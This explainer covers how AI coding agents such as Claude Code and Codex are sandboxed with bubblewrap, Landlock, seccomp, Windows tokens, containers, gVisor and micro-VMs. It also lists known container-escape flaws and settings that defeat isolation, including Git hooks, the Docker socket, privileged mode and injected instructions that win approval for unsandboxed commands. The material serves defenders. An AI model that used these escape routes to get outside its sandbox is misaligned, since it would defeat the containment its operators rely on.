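Linux offers several narrower mechanisms, and agent makers combine them.

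Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system. The view starts out empty, and the caller adds folders from the host, either read-only or writable. Arch Linux's *bwrap*, the manual page for the command, explains that these options take effect in the order given, so a later one can cover part of an earlier one. The following incomplete example shows the idea:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
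      --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
      --ro-bind /home/dev/project/.git /home/dev/project/.git \
      --unshare-net --new-session \
      pytest
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The second makes the project writable, and the third makes the project's `.git` folder read-only again. `--unshare-net` gives the command a private network with only a loopback device, which carries connections from a machine to itself. A test can start a web server and connect to it, but it can't reach the internet or the servers on the host.

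Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option disconnects the sandboxed command from the user's terminal. Without it, a command that shares the terminal may be able to feed keystrokes into it, which the user's own shell would then execute outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap's maintainers recorded this flaw as CVE-2017-5226.

The caller is responsible for each of those details. Bubblewrap's maintainers write that the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap" and that whoever constructs the arguments must define the security model. Some programs, including the game platform Steam, use bubblewrap only to rearrange files. They can pass the option `--not-a-security-boundary`, which makes bubblewrap skip certain setup failures with a warning instead of refusing to run the command. The same failed read-only mount that is only a nuisance for Steam would be a security breach for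 a coding agent.

Landlock restricts access by file path and needs no administrator rights. A process builds a set of rules, such as "read and execute anything under `/usr`", and applies it to itself. Salaün explains that the kernel checks permission to read or write when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write. As with Seatbelt, files already open when the rules take effect are exempt. A process can layer up to 16 rule sets but can never remove one, and an access succeeds only if every layer permits it.

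Within a layer, Landlock rules only grant access. A rule that makes the project writable also makes its `.git` folder writable, and no other rule in that layer can exclude the folder. Bubblewrap can keep `.git` read-only with one extra mount. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, reported that Codex used Landlock for files on Linux, but by May 2026 OpenAI listed bubblewrap as the default. Landlock's inability to exclude a subfolder may be part of the reason for the change.

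Landlock can also limit network connections, but only by port, not by destination. A program allowed to use port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, can contact any server on that port. Landlock can also block less on older kernels. Control over TCP, which carries most web traffic, arrived in version 4 of its interface, and control over UDP, which carries most DNS lookups, only in version 10. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. This is a sensible way to protect as many users as possible, but it means the same agent can enforce different boundaries on two laptops. On a kernel with only the TCP rules, code that can't open a web page might still send data out in DNS lookups.

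Seccomp lets a process install a small filter program that the kernel runs every time that process or one of its children makes a system call. The filter can check the call's number and direct arguments, then allow the call, make it fail or kill the process. It can't follow a pointer, an argument that gives only the memory address of the data. File names are passed this way, so seccomp can block the opening of all files but can't block a password file while allowing a source file.

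The limitation is deliberate, because if the filter read the name from memory, another thread could change the name after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and recommends it as one tool for building sandboxes. Codex's developers used filtering to block the calls that open network connections. Such a filter also has to check which processor convention a call uses, because the same number can stand for different calls under different conventions. Without that check, the filter may let the wrong call through.

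| Mechanism | What it checks or changes | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Compares each requested resource with a profile | When a program asks for the resource | Files already open stay usable |
| Bubblewrap | Replaces the command's view of files and the network | Before the command starts | Anything the caller mounts is available to an attacker |
| Landlock | Compares file paths and network ports with rules | When a program opens a file or uses a port | No exceptions inside a permitted folder, and no rules for particular servers |
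| Seccomp | Compares the system call's number and direct arguments with a filter | At every system call | Can't see which file a call concerns |

### The usual policy and what it does for the user

Codex uses these mechanisms to enforce nearly the same default policy as Claude Code. Commands can read broadly, write only in the workspace, and use the network only if the user allows it. Codex also counts temporary folders such as `/tmp` as part of the workspace.

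Read access is broad because tools such as `pytest` need the Python interpreter, dozens of libraries and various configuration files, which sit in different places on different machines. If a list of allowed paths omitted one of them, the test would fail for a reason unrelated to the code. Write access is easier to confine because most development work changes files only in the project.

The limits on files and the network depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. Without the network limit, hostile code could read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter a program or startup script that the user later runs outside the sandbox, with network access.

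Some files inside the workspace need protection for the same reason. Git can run scripts called hooks, stored in a project's `.git` folder, when the developer performs certain actions. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, that hook could run outside the sandbox at the developer's next commit. Codex therefore keeps `.git` read-only, along with the `.codex` and `.agents` folders, and leaves the rest of the workspace writable.

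With such a boundary in place, the agent loop no longer has to prompt the user before every command. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. It did not publish the number of sessions or the kinds of work behind the figure, and its engineers may not be typical users.

The figure measures how often users are interrupted, not how many attacks are stopped. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so although people may read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, most of the security gain has to come from what the kernel blocks.

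### How OpenAI built the Codex sandbox for Windows

Windows has no ready-made tool that enforces this policy, so OpenAI had to assemble one. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen describes the failed attempts and the one that worked. When he joined the team in September 2025, people using Codex on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access.

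OpenAI considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer was the obvious candidate, and is one of the boundaries Microsoft says it defends. But it suits an app whose developers know in advance exactly which resources the app needs. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the agent decides to use, so nobody could list the resources it needs in advance.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, which makes it a much stronger barrier, and it runs almost any software. However, Codex needs to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools, and OpenAI would have had to copy all of that into the virtual machine or connect it. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable in the Home editions of Windows.

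The last candidate was integrity levels, the low, medium or high labels that Windows gives processes and files. A process can't write to a file with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and relabelled the workspace as low, and Windows would have blocked writes everywhere else. But any other low-integrity process on the machine, such as one an attacker had taken over, could then have written to the workspace too.

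OpenAI's prototype limited writes with a Windows feature called a write-restricted token. Every Windows process carries a token, which records the identity the process acts under and its privileges. Every file has an access control list, which states what each identity may do with the file. A write-restricted token also carries a short list of extra identities, and the process can write to a file only if both the user's own account and at least one of the extra identities have permission.

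The extra list lets OpenAI draw a line that ignores how powerful the user is. Codex creates an artificial identity named `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no person, and gives it permission to write in the workspace. It explicitly denies that identity the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. The extra list contains `sandbox-write`, the identity of the current login session and the built-in group Everyone. Some typical cases work out as follows:

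| File the command tries to change | Does the user have permission? | Does the extra list have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the workspace | Yes | Yes, through `sandbox-write` | Succeeds |
| The project's `.git` folder | Yes | No, explicitly denied | Fails |
| Private document elsewhere | Yes | No | Fails |
| Protected system file | No | Not relevant | Fails |
| File that Everyone may change | Yes | Yes, through Everyone | Succeeds |

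The last row follows from the design. If a folder outside the workspace already lets everyone write to it, a sandboxed command can write to it too. Reads go through only the ordinary check, so a sandboxed command in the prototype could read whatever the user could.

**Limiting the network.** The prototype was much weaker at restricting network access. OpenAI wanted it to work without administrator rights, which are generally needed to add Windows firewall rules. Codex instead changed the settings it passed to each command. Many programs check these settings for the address of a proxy, an intermediary for network traffic, so Codex supplied an address where nothing was listening. It also made Git's remote connections fail immediately and placed dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` where the command would find them before the real ones.

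Many ordinary tools failed to connect, but the block was only advisory. A program could bypass it by ignoring the proxy variables and opening its own connection, and Wiesen points out that plenty of innocent software does this. An enforced restriction holds no matter how the program is written, because the operating system rejects the action.

**Why enforcement needed new accounts.** OpenAI decided to use the firewall after all, but found that no rule could single out the agent's commands. Windows can't match a rule against the extra identities in a token. A rule for the user's account would have blocked the user's browser too. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't have covered the Python or Git processes it started, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the machine. Blocking a port would also have cut off the user's other software that needed it.

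To solve this, Codex now runs commands under a different account. It creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the offline one. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, so the two write checks remain. The user must approve administrator access once, during setup.

A Windows account normally can't read another user's profile folder, so the setup program has to grant the new accounts permission to read the locations that developers' tools need. It does this in the background on a best-effort basis, because changing permissions on large folders is slow. It also has to encrypt the new accounts' passwords and store them where the sandboxed commands can't read them. Windows didn't reliably let `codex.exe` start a restricted process under another account, so OpenAI added a small runner program. `codex.exe`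 starts the runner as the sandbox user, and the runner creates the restricted token and launches the command.

The redesigned Windows version is clumsier than the macOS one because Codex may have to rewrite permissions across a whole project when the policy changes, while on macOS it can generate a new profile. But the redesign lets OpenAI make a much stronger claim about security. With the prototype, it could claim only that cooperative tools would fail to connect, and hostile code that sent data out would have been out of scope. With the firewall, it can claim that no command running as the offline user can open an outbound connection, and an engineer can test this. The design also now relies partly on the separation between user accounts, one of the boundaries Microsoft has said it will defend.

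OpenAI's documentation still offered both versions in May 2026, as settings called "elevated" and "unelevated". A company that doesn't let its developers approve administrator prompts may well end up using the unelevated one. Its threat model should then not assume that the sandbox will keep hostile code off the network.

### What a restricted process can still reach

When the policy is sound and the kernel enforces it, a command can't change files outside the workspace or access the network, which prevents a large share of ordinary accidents and many attacks. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent deleted the wrong branches on a shared server. Under these restrictions, someone would have had to grant it network access first.

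Secrets are less well protected. Under the default policy in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command can read the entire computer apart from certain denied folders. The cloud credentials in the February 2026 exercise were in the user's home folder, so the network limit would have been their only protection from the attacker. The network limit also doesn't keep secrets from the model provider, because whatever a command prints becomes part of the model's input and leaves the machine with the next request to the model.

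Claude Code's users can narrow read access by blocking the home folder and then allowing the project again. This is somewhat inconvenient because many tools keep their settings in the home folder. File rules don't cover environment variables, the named settings that a process passes to its children, and developers often keep access tokens in them. Bubblewrap has an option that clears these variables before the command starts.

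Other gaps come from the policy, which the kernel enforces even if it is unsafe. The most serious gaps let sandboxed commands reach services outside the sandbox. Docker's background service, for example, accepts requests through a socket file and can start containers with access to the host's disk. Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use this socket effectively gives it access to the host. Bubblewrap's maintainers give a similar warning about D-Bus, a Linux message system through which a program can ask a system service to run commands.

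Broad write permissions can have the same effect. For example, a user might add a folder of installed programs to the writable list to stop a build tool from failing. Hostile code can then replace a program in that folder that the user or another account later runs without restrictions.

The timing of a check can also leave a gap. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, which can wrap a whole agent, blocks writes to Git hooks and several configuration files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects these files in repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux it lists the blocked files once, at launch. It reliably covers those at the top level of the project and does a quick search for nested copies, but it doesn't protect those in a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything a session created.

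Users can also approve running commands outside the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The request goes through the normal permission process, so protection again depends on a person reading a prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can let a command through. Administrators can disable the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox. Codex also asks for approval when a command needs more than the sandbox allows.

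The last exposure is the host's kernel, and no change to the policy removes it. Every system call from a restricted process goes to the same kernel that protects the user's files and enforces the restrictions. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in that kernel can defeat the restrictions, whether they come from Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock or Windows token checks. A threat model for this tier therefore has to list the whole kernel, a very large program, as trusted.

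Sandboxing can add to this exposure. Bubblewrap builds its separate view without administrator rights by using user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary process administrator-like powers inside a private area. Those powers let the process call parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't. Bubblewrap's maintainers cite a 2016 flaw that gave ordinary users full control of a machine in this way. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI explain how to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. Bubblewrap can also stop the commands it runs from creating more namespaces, and the newest version of Landlock can restrict them too.

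Seccomp is the main tool for shrinking what remains, because a process can't exploit a system call it can't make. A filter that blocks only network calls, as in the Codex design that Willison described, leaves most of the kernel's other functions available. A stricter filter would suit a program with a narrow job, but a coding agent has to run compilers, debuggers and package managers, which together use many system calls.

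## Running tools in a container

The process sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex leave most of the disk readable so that tools can find their interpreters and libraries. A container doesn't need the host's copies because it starts from an image, a package of files that holds the interpreter, libraries and tools for a job. A command in the container sees those files instead of the host's. The developer's login keys aren't in the image, so the command can't read them unless someone gives it access.

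On Linux, a program called a container runtime builds a container out of several kernel features and then starts the command in it. The most common runtime is runc. Docker, which developers use on their own machines, and Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, both normally depend on it.

### What a container is made of

Namespaces limit what a process can see. A mount namespace gives the container its own tree of folders, a process namespace its own list of running programs, and a network namespace its own network devices and addresses. Inside the container, `pytest` may run as process number 1 and be unable to see the developer's browser, though the host's kernel still lists both. Bubblewrap builds its restricted views from the same feature, so containers are closer to the process-local tier than the separate name suggests.

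A user namespace translates account numbers, so that root (the administrator account) inside the container can be an account with no privileges outside it. Docker doesn't turn this on by default, so root in an ordinary Docker container is also root on the host, and only the other restrictions limit what it can do.

Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. These limits matter because a runaway test can freeze a laptop without accessing any files outside its container. Docker doesn't limit memory or processor time by default.

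Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, and a container can keep some of them without the rest. `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets a process reconfigure the network, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` lets it mount disks and perform many other operations. Docker leaves root in a container with fourteen capabilities, enough to install packages and change a file's owner but not to mount a disk.

Docker also installs a seccomp filter, which refuses system calls by number. By default, it blocks a few dozen of the more than three hundred calls, mostly administrative or obsolete ones. Many Linux systems add AppArmor or SELinux, kernel modules that apply further access rules to each process.

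### Following one file into the host's kernel

Suppose the developer has mounted `/home/dev/project` in the container under the name `/work`, and `pytest` opens `/work/test_login.py`.

1. Python makes a system call with that path. The processor switches to the kernel's code, and since the container has no kernel of its own, this is the host's kernel.
2. The seccomp filter checks the call's number and lets it through, because almost every program has to open files.
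3. The kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace and finds that it leads to `/home/dev/project/test_login.py` on the host's disk.
4. The kernel compares the process's account and capabilities with the file's permissions.
5. The kernel returns a number that `pytest` can use to read the file. When `pytest` does so, the kernel supplies the contents from the page cache, a store of recently used file data that it keeps in memory for the whole machine.

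Every barrier in this sequence is a check or a lookup inside the host's kernel. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* describes the problem as shared state, because containers on a host use the same network code, file caches and memory allocators, and a flaw in any of these affects every container.

On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop runs all the containers in a hidden virtual machine, because Linux containers need a Linux kernel. Code that escapes a container lands in the virtual machine first. This gives some protection, but Docker Desktop normally shares the user's home folder with the virtual machine, so the escaped code may still be able to reach the user's login keys.

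### What the container protects

If Claude's commands in Anthropic's February exercise had run in a container with only the project mounted, the command to read the cloud credentials would have found no such file. Code in the container also can't see the host's other processes, which protects secrets those processes hold in memory. A package installed in the container changes only the container's copy of Python. If the package's installation script plants malicious code there, the developer's other projects don't pick it up, and deleting the container removes it.

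Hostile code in a container can still change anything in a project folder mounted as writable, including the Git hooks that Codex's process sandbox keeps read-only, unless the developer protects them separately. Docker also gives containers internet access by default, so a container with default settings restricts the network less than Codex's sandbox does. For any container that runs Claude Code, Anthropic advises checking which mounts are writable, which credentials are reachable inside and which outgoing connections the network policy allows.

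### Flaws in the shared kernel

On 30 April 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warned customers of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its service for running containers, about a kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). A logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code let an ordinary user overwrite the page cache's copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. A program in one container could therefore alter the cached copy of a privileged program that the host or another container would later run.

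Mounting a folder read-only did not protect it from the flaw, because the attack needed only read access. Tools that check files for tampering could also miss the attack, because the files on disk stayed the same, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*. The university lists kernels from version 4.14 onward as affected and notes that the flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Updating the container's image didn't help either. Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains that an image doesn't include the kernel it runs on, so whoever maintains the host has to apply the fix.

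On 4 May, Google listed patched versions of Container-Optimized OS, its Linux system for servers that run containers. In the same bulletin, it advised customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common".

Events over the next two weeks supported that advice. Between 30 April and 14 May, Google Cloud published five GKE bulletins, including the one for Copy Fail, about kernel flaws that let a local attacker gain more privileges on the server. Exposure to one pair of flaws, named DirtyFrag, depended partly on configuration. One route to the host required the attacker to create a new namespace and gain `CAP_NET_ADMIN` there. GKE's default seccomp filter blocks the necessary system call, so it protected clusters in Autopilot mode, where Google manages the settings. Containers that had been explicitly granted `CAP_NET_ADMIN` were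 still exposed.

The same filter did not protect Autopilot clusters from Copy Fail. A filter helps only if exploiting the flaw requires a system call that it blocks, and nobody can know that in advance. A filter is still worth having, especially on Kubernetes, which, unlike Docker, doesn't apply a seccomp filter unless an administrator enables one.

Attackers are known to have exploited a Linux kernel flaw that Red Hat disclosed on 1 July. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) traces it to a wrong length calculation in the code that splits large network packets. A user inside a container could exploit the flaw to take over the host and bypass SELinux. It affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 but not version 9. UW–Madison dates the error to Linux 6.0 and warns that other distributions with kernels in the affected range are also vulnerable. Red Hat had begun releasing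 fixes by 6 July and had finished by 14 July. On 28 August, a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium for shared scientific computing, reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It is unclear from the notice whether those attacks started in containers.

Red Hat's temporary workaround was to disable user namespaces, because they let an ordinary user create the network namespace that the attack requires. But some containers rely on user namespaces for protection, and Red Hat warns that the workaround breaks containers that run without administrator rights. A less drastic option is to let the runtime create a user namespace for the container and use a seccomp filter to stop the code inside from creating more, though the kernel still needs the update in either case.

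### Flaws in the program that starts containers

A container can fail to isolate code even if the kernel has no flaws, because the privileged program that creates the container can have its own. On 5 November 2025, Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, disclosed three flaws in one such program, runc, each of which could give hostile code control of the host. Sarai traces all three to how runc handles `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information and settings as files (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025).

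Some settings in `/proc` govern the whole host, so runc covers the sensitive ones before it starts the container's command. It also writes to `/proc` to apply AppArmor or SELinux rules. During this work, it relied on files inside the container that an attacker could replace. In CVE-2025-31133, runc didn't make sure that the harmless file it used as a cover was the real one. CVE-2025-52565 is nearly the same mistake with the container's console device. In CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect runc's own writes to a different setting. A privileged program therefore must not trust anything in a folder that untrusted code has prepared, even between checking a file and using it.

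CVE-2025-52565 affected runc from version 1.0.0-rc3, and the other two affected every known version. To exploit them, an attacker had to influence how the container started, for instance by supplying the image or the Dockerfile, which tells Docker how to build the image. Running `pytest` in a container from a fixed, trusted image doesn't give an agent that influence, but being able to write a Dockerfile and have the host build it does, and coding agents routinely build images.

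The flaws also show how layers of defence can fail together. AppArmor's usual rules would have blocked attacks through CVE-2025-31133, and SELinux's would have blocked those through CVE-2025-52565. But runc applies those rules, and an attacker could use CVE-2025-52881 to keep them from taking effect. User namespaces and non-root accounts protected better against the first two flaws, because with either in place the kernel refuses the container's write to a host setting. For CVE-2025-52881, where runc does the writing, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root rights, which stops most of the harmful writes.

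Projects differed on whether the flaws were security problems. Sarai scored each at 7.3 out of 10 for runc itself and warned that an analyst would probably score them much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. The runtimes youki and crun had similar flaws, and their developers prepared patches. LXC, another container system, also appeared to have similar bugs, but its policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure, so the project doesn't count such an escape as a security issue. That policy is defensible because it points users to a safer configuration.

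Sarai had warned vendors privately on 16 October, so the fix was ready on the day of disclosure. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) delivered the hurried fix on 4 November, but the update broke some existing setups until Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) repaired them on 24 November.

The containerd service fetches images and calls runc to start containers. In June 2026, Google Cloud reported five flaws in containerd. Through the worst of them, anyone with permission to create containers on a cluster could also run commands on the host or attach the host's folders to a container. The most serious was rated critical for containerd but only high for GKE, because an attacker needed that permission first. This matters for an agent platform that creates a container for each session, because some component of the platform must have that permission.

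| Flaw | Component at fault | Who was affected | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runc flaws, November 2025 | Container runtime | Users of runc who start containers from untrusted images or Dockerfiles | Same day as disclosure, 20 days after the private warning |
| Copy Fail, April 2026 | Kernel's cryptographic code | Kernels from 4.14 on, including all standard GKE clusters | 4 days on Container-Optimized OS |
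| DirtyFrag, May 2026 | Kernel's network code | GKE servers, except where the default filter or a missing module blocked the attack | 44 days on Container-Optimized OS |
| IPv6 fragmentation flaw, July 2026 | Kernel's network code | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and other systems with affected kernels | 13 days for all of Red Hat's fixes |
| Five containerd flaws, June 2026 | Container service | All GKE configurations | 2 days on Container-Optimized OS |

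These times run from the vendor's first public notice to the date it listed the fix. Administrators then had to install the fix, so systems were exposed for longer. A team that runs hostile code in ordinary containers should expect days or weeks at a time when that code could escape through a publicly known flaw, and should plan for them, for example by moving risky jobs to another tier.

### Settings that give the boundary away

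An attacker can escape many containers without exploiting a flaw, because someone has configured them to reach the host. The clearest case is privileged mode, which a user turns on by adding `--privileged` to a Docker command. This gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and switches off the seccomp filter and AppArmor rules. Root in such a container can mount the host's disk. Developers often use the flag to get a tool working, for example to run Docker inside a container, and the command's output looks the same with or without it.

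Mounting the host's Docker socket has much the same effect, just as access to that socket undoes a process sandbox. Other settings do less damage. Mounting the whole home folder gives the login keys back to the agent. Host networking puts the container on the host's network, where it can reach services that accept connections only from the same machine.

Security features can also conflict. Anthropic's example container for Claude Code blocks unapproved connections with a firewall, but setting firewall rules from inside a container requires `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the same capability that exposed containers to DirtyFrag. The firewall is probably worth it, since data theft is a much more common worry than a kernel exploit. A team can avoid the conflict by setting the rules from the host or by running the agent's commands under an account that can't use the capability.

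A similar conflict arises if a developer runs Claude Code's process sandbox inside a container for extra protection. Bubblewrap needs rights that an unprivileged container lacks, so Claude Code has to use a weaker version of the sandbox there.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, keeps the container's format but changes which program answers its system calls. gVisor's developers call it an application kernel, to distinguish it from a virtual machine and from a filter. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that reimplements much of Linux. The Sentry's authors wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

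When `pytest` tries to open `/work/test_login.py` under gVisor, gVisor intercepts the system call before it reaches the host's kernel and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry looks up the path in its own table of folders and applies its own permission check. Because `/work` is a folder on the host, the Sentry must then make its own system call to the host's kernel to open the file, using access that a separate helper process, the Gofer, has already given it. It then returns a file number to `pytest`. Operators can choose a stricter setting in which only the Gofer opens files. If `pytest` instead requests a list of running processes, the Sentry can provide it from its own records.

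The host's kernel still opens a file in this example, but the Sentry composes the request, so hostile code can't pass the host unusual arguments designed to trigger a bug. According to gVisor's security model, the Sentry passes no call straight through and leaves out specialised kernel features. It also runs under its own seccomp filter and with an empty view of the host's files. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore still needs another flaw to reach the host.

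Google's bulletins offer some evidence that this works. None of the six kernel flaws in the five bulletins from April and May 2026 affected containers in GKE Sandbox, which uses gVisor and micro-VMs, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*. Copy Fail probably didn't affect them because the attack needed a special type of socket from the host's kernel, and the Sentry doesn't normally open host sockets for code inside the container. Google developed gVisor and sells the service, so it isn't neutral, but customers could test its specific claims.

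gVisor does much less against flaws in the software that launches it. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the documentation for a project that runs agents' code on clusters, states that even with a container escape an attacker reaches only gVisor's kernel. That is too optimistic. Google Cloud notes that containerd processes image labels and device mounts on the host before it starts gVisor, so the flaws of June 2026 could do their damage before the substitute kernel was running.

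### What gVisor costs in speed and compatibility

Every system call goes through the Sentry, which slows programs that make many calls. A test suite that opens thousands of small files slows down more than a long calculation, which runs directly on the processor.

The other drawback is compatibility. gVisor's developers must reimplement in the Sentry every kernel feature that a program uses, and a program that depends on a missing or slightly different feature will fail. This gap has narrowed, and in September 2026 the developers announced support for full desktop applications and for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems.

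The best figures on gVisor's compatibility come from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers ran test cases under both runc and gVisor, making more than 74,000 comparisons, and looked for cases that failed only under gVisor. They found and resolved compatibility problems that affected about 1.7% of the test cases. Their post for gVisor (2026) describes how a language model examined the logs and source code to find the cause of each failure. The causes included bugs in gVisor, differences in the environment, faulty tests, and race conditions in the tested programs, which are errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order.

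Even a rate of 1.7% could be a nuisance for a coding agent, which may try to repair working code when a test fails because of gVisor. Teams with a fixed set of projects can run their tests once under each runtime, as Tencent did, and deal with the differences before any agent sees them.

### What gVisor promises to stop

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* is one of the most precise statements of scope that any isolation tool has. A problem normally receives a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, only if it crosses the sandbox boundary, the attacker didn't control the sandbox's configuration, and the same problem wouldn't occur without gVisor. The page applies these rules to a series of examples, including the following:

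| What the hostile code does | Does gVisor treat it as a flaw? |
|---|---|
| Runs code on the host, starting as root in the sandbox | Yes |
| Reads files in another sandbox on the same host | Yes |
| Gains root rights inside its own sandbox | No, because the damage stays inside |
| Reads a host folder that the configuration mounted | No, because the mount exists for that purpose |
| Starts an unsandboxed container through the host's Docker socket | No, because a secure deployment doesn't expose the socket |
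| Attacks Linux's network code after the operator turned on host networking | No, because the flaw belongs to Linux |

An attack on the Sentry alone is a notable bug but doesn't count as an escape, since the attacker must also break through the Linux restrictions around it.

gVisor's developers point out that a service built on gVisor may promise more. GKE Autopilot, for example, restricts which host folders a customer can mount. If a customer finds a way around that restriction, gVisor has worked as designed and GKE has a vulnerability. The operator who writes the configuration takes on the responsibility for it, as with smolagents' local executor, but gVisor's page gives clearer notice. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a sandbox problem to the gVisor team, which released a fix the following week and said that exploiting it required a non-standard setting that its documentation discourages.

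According to its security model, gVisor also offers little protection against side channels, in which code extracts secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware, such as how long a memory access takes. It relies on the host's control groups to stop code from using up memory or processor time, and on separate network rules to limit connections. It can't protect a vulnerable service on the host that the sandbox is allowed to contact, and the developers warn that a sandbox doesn't replace a secure architecture.

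### Protecting the provider in claude.ai

claude.ai is a good match for these promises. Claude's code runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, so a hostile program can't touch the files on the user's computer. The assets in Anthropic's threat model are its own infrastructure and the data of its other customers.

Who the attacker may be depends on where the tools run. On a developer's laptop, the user is the person to protect, even if they are sometimes careless. On claude.ai, anyone with an account can ask Claude to run code, so the user may be the attacker and has unlimited time to prepare. Approval prompts would be worthless here because the attacker would approve them. The provider has to assume that hostile code will run and make sure that it can't reach the host or another customer's session. Either breach would count as a flaw in gVisor, but damage to a mounted project, the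 laptop user's main worry, is outside its scope.

Anthropic deletes the container's files after each session, so none carry over to the next. But gVisor covers only part of the system. Most of the security work before launch went into network configuration, the way internal services verify one another, and the software that assigns containers to sessions. Anthropic focused its review on these newer parts because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks. That choice fits its later experience across its products, where the company reports that the standard isolation tools held and the failures came from components it had built itself, most notably a network proxy in Claude Cowork. This is the company's own account, and some escapes may have gone unnoticed.

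In this arrangement, Claude can work only with what the user uploads or connects. It has no access to the project on the user's disk and no workspace that lasts beyond the session. This is fine for analysing a spreadsheet but awkward for a developer who wants an agent to work on the same code for weeks.

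## Running tools in a micro-VM

gVisor's developers had to reimplement much of Linux to keep hostile code away from the host's kernel. A virtual machine gets a similar separation with an ordinary Linux kernel, because the boundary lies below that kernel instead of above it. The agent can have a complete Linux system with administrator rights, and an attacker who takes over its kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine, and Docker uses micro-VMs for its agent sandboxes on laptops and, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), on its own servers too.

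### How the processor separates the guest

Most modern processors have a mode for running guests. In this mode, the guest's kernel can start programs, switch between them and manage memory at nearly full speed without involving the host. When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from a disk, the processor pauses it and hands control to the host's kernel in a step called a VM exit.

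The processor isolates the guest's memory by translating every address twice. When `pytest` reads from an address, a table controlled by the guest's kernel converts it into a location in the guest's memory. A second table, controlled by the host, converts that location into one in the computer's physical memory. Root in the guest can rewrite the first table but not the second. If the second table has no entry for the host's own memory, no address the guest uses can lead there.

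On a Linux host, KVM, which is part of the kernel, runs the guest, maintains the second table and handles the simplest exits. It passes the other exits to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process that emulates the guest's devices.

### Opening the same file from a guest

Suppose the developer has copied the project onto a virtual disk, which the guest mounts as `/work`. On the host, the disk is one large file. `pytest` opens and reads `/work/test_login.py`.

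1. Python makes the same system call as in a container, but the processor switches to the guest's kernel.
2. The guest's kernel looks up the path in its own file system, checks the permissions and returns a file number. If its own page cache already holds the contents, it supplies them, and no request reaches the host.
3. Otherwise, the guest's disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory. The request asks for some blocks at a certain position on the disk and contains no file name.
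4. The driver signals the virtual disk. This causes a VM exit, and KVM alerts the monitor.
5. The monitor checks that the blocks lie within the virtual disk and makes a system call to the host's kernel to read them from the disk file. It places them in the guest's memory and signals that they are ready.

In a container, the host's kernel looks up the path that hostile code supplies, whereas in a micro-VM it only reads part of a file that the monitor has already opened. Code that exploited the Copy Fail flaw in a micro-VM would alter the guest kernel's page cache and could become root in the guest, but the attack wouldn't reach the host's separate page cache.

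The separation also has drawbacks. The host can't keep `.git` read-only while leaving the rest of the project writable, because it handles only numbered disk blocks, not files. Security software on the host can't easily tell which programs are running in the guest. The agent's edits also don't appear in the developer's editor until someone copies them back. Many products avoid the copying by sharing a host folder with the guest, so the host again has to process the guest's file requests.

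### What Firecracker leaves out

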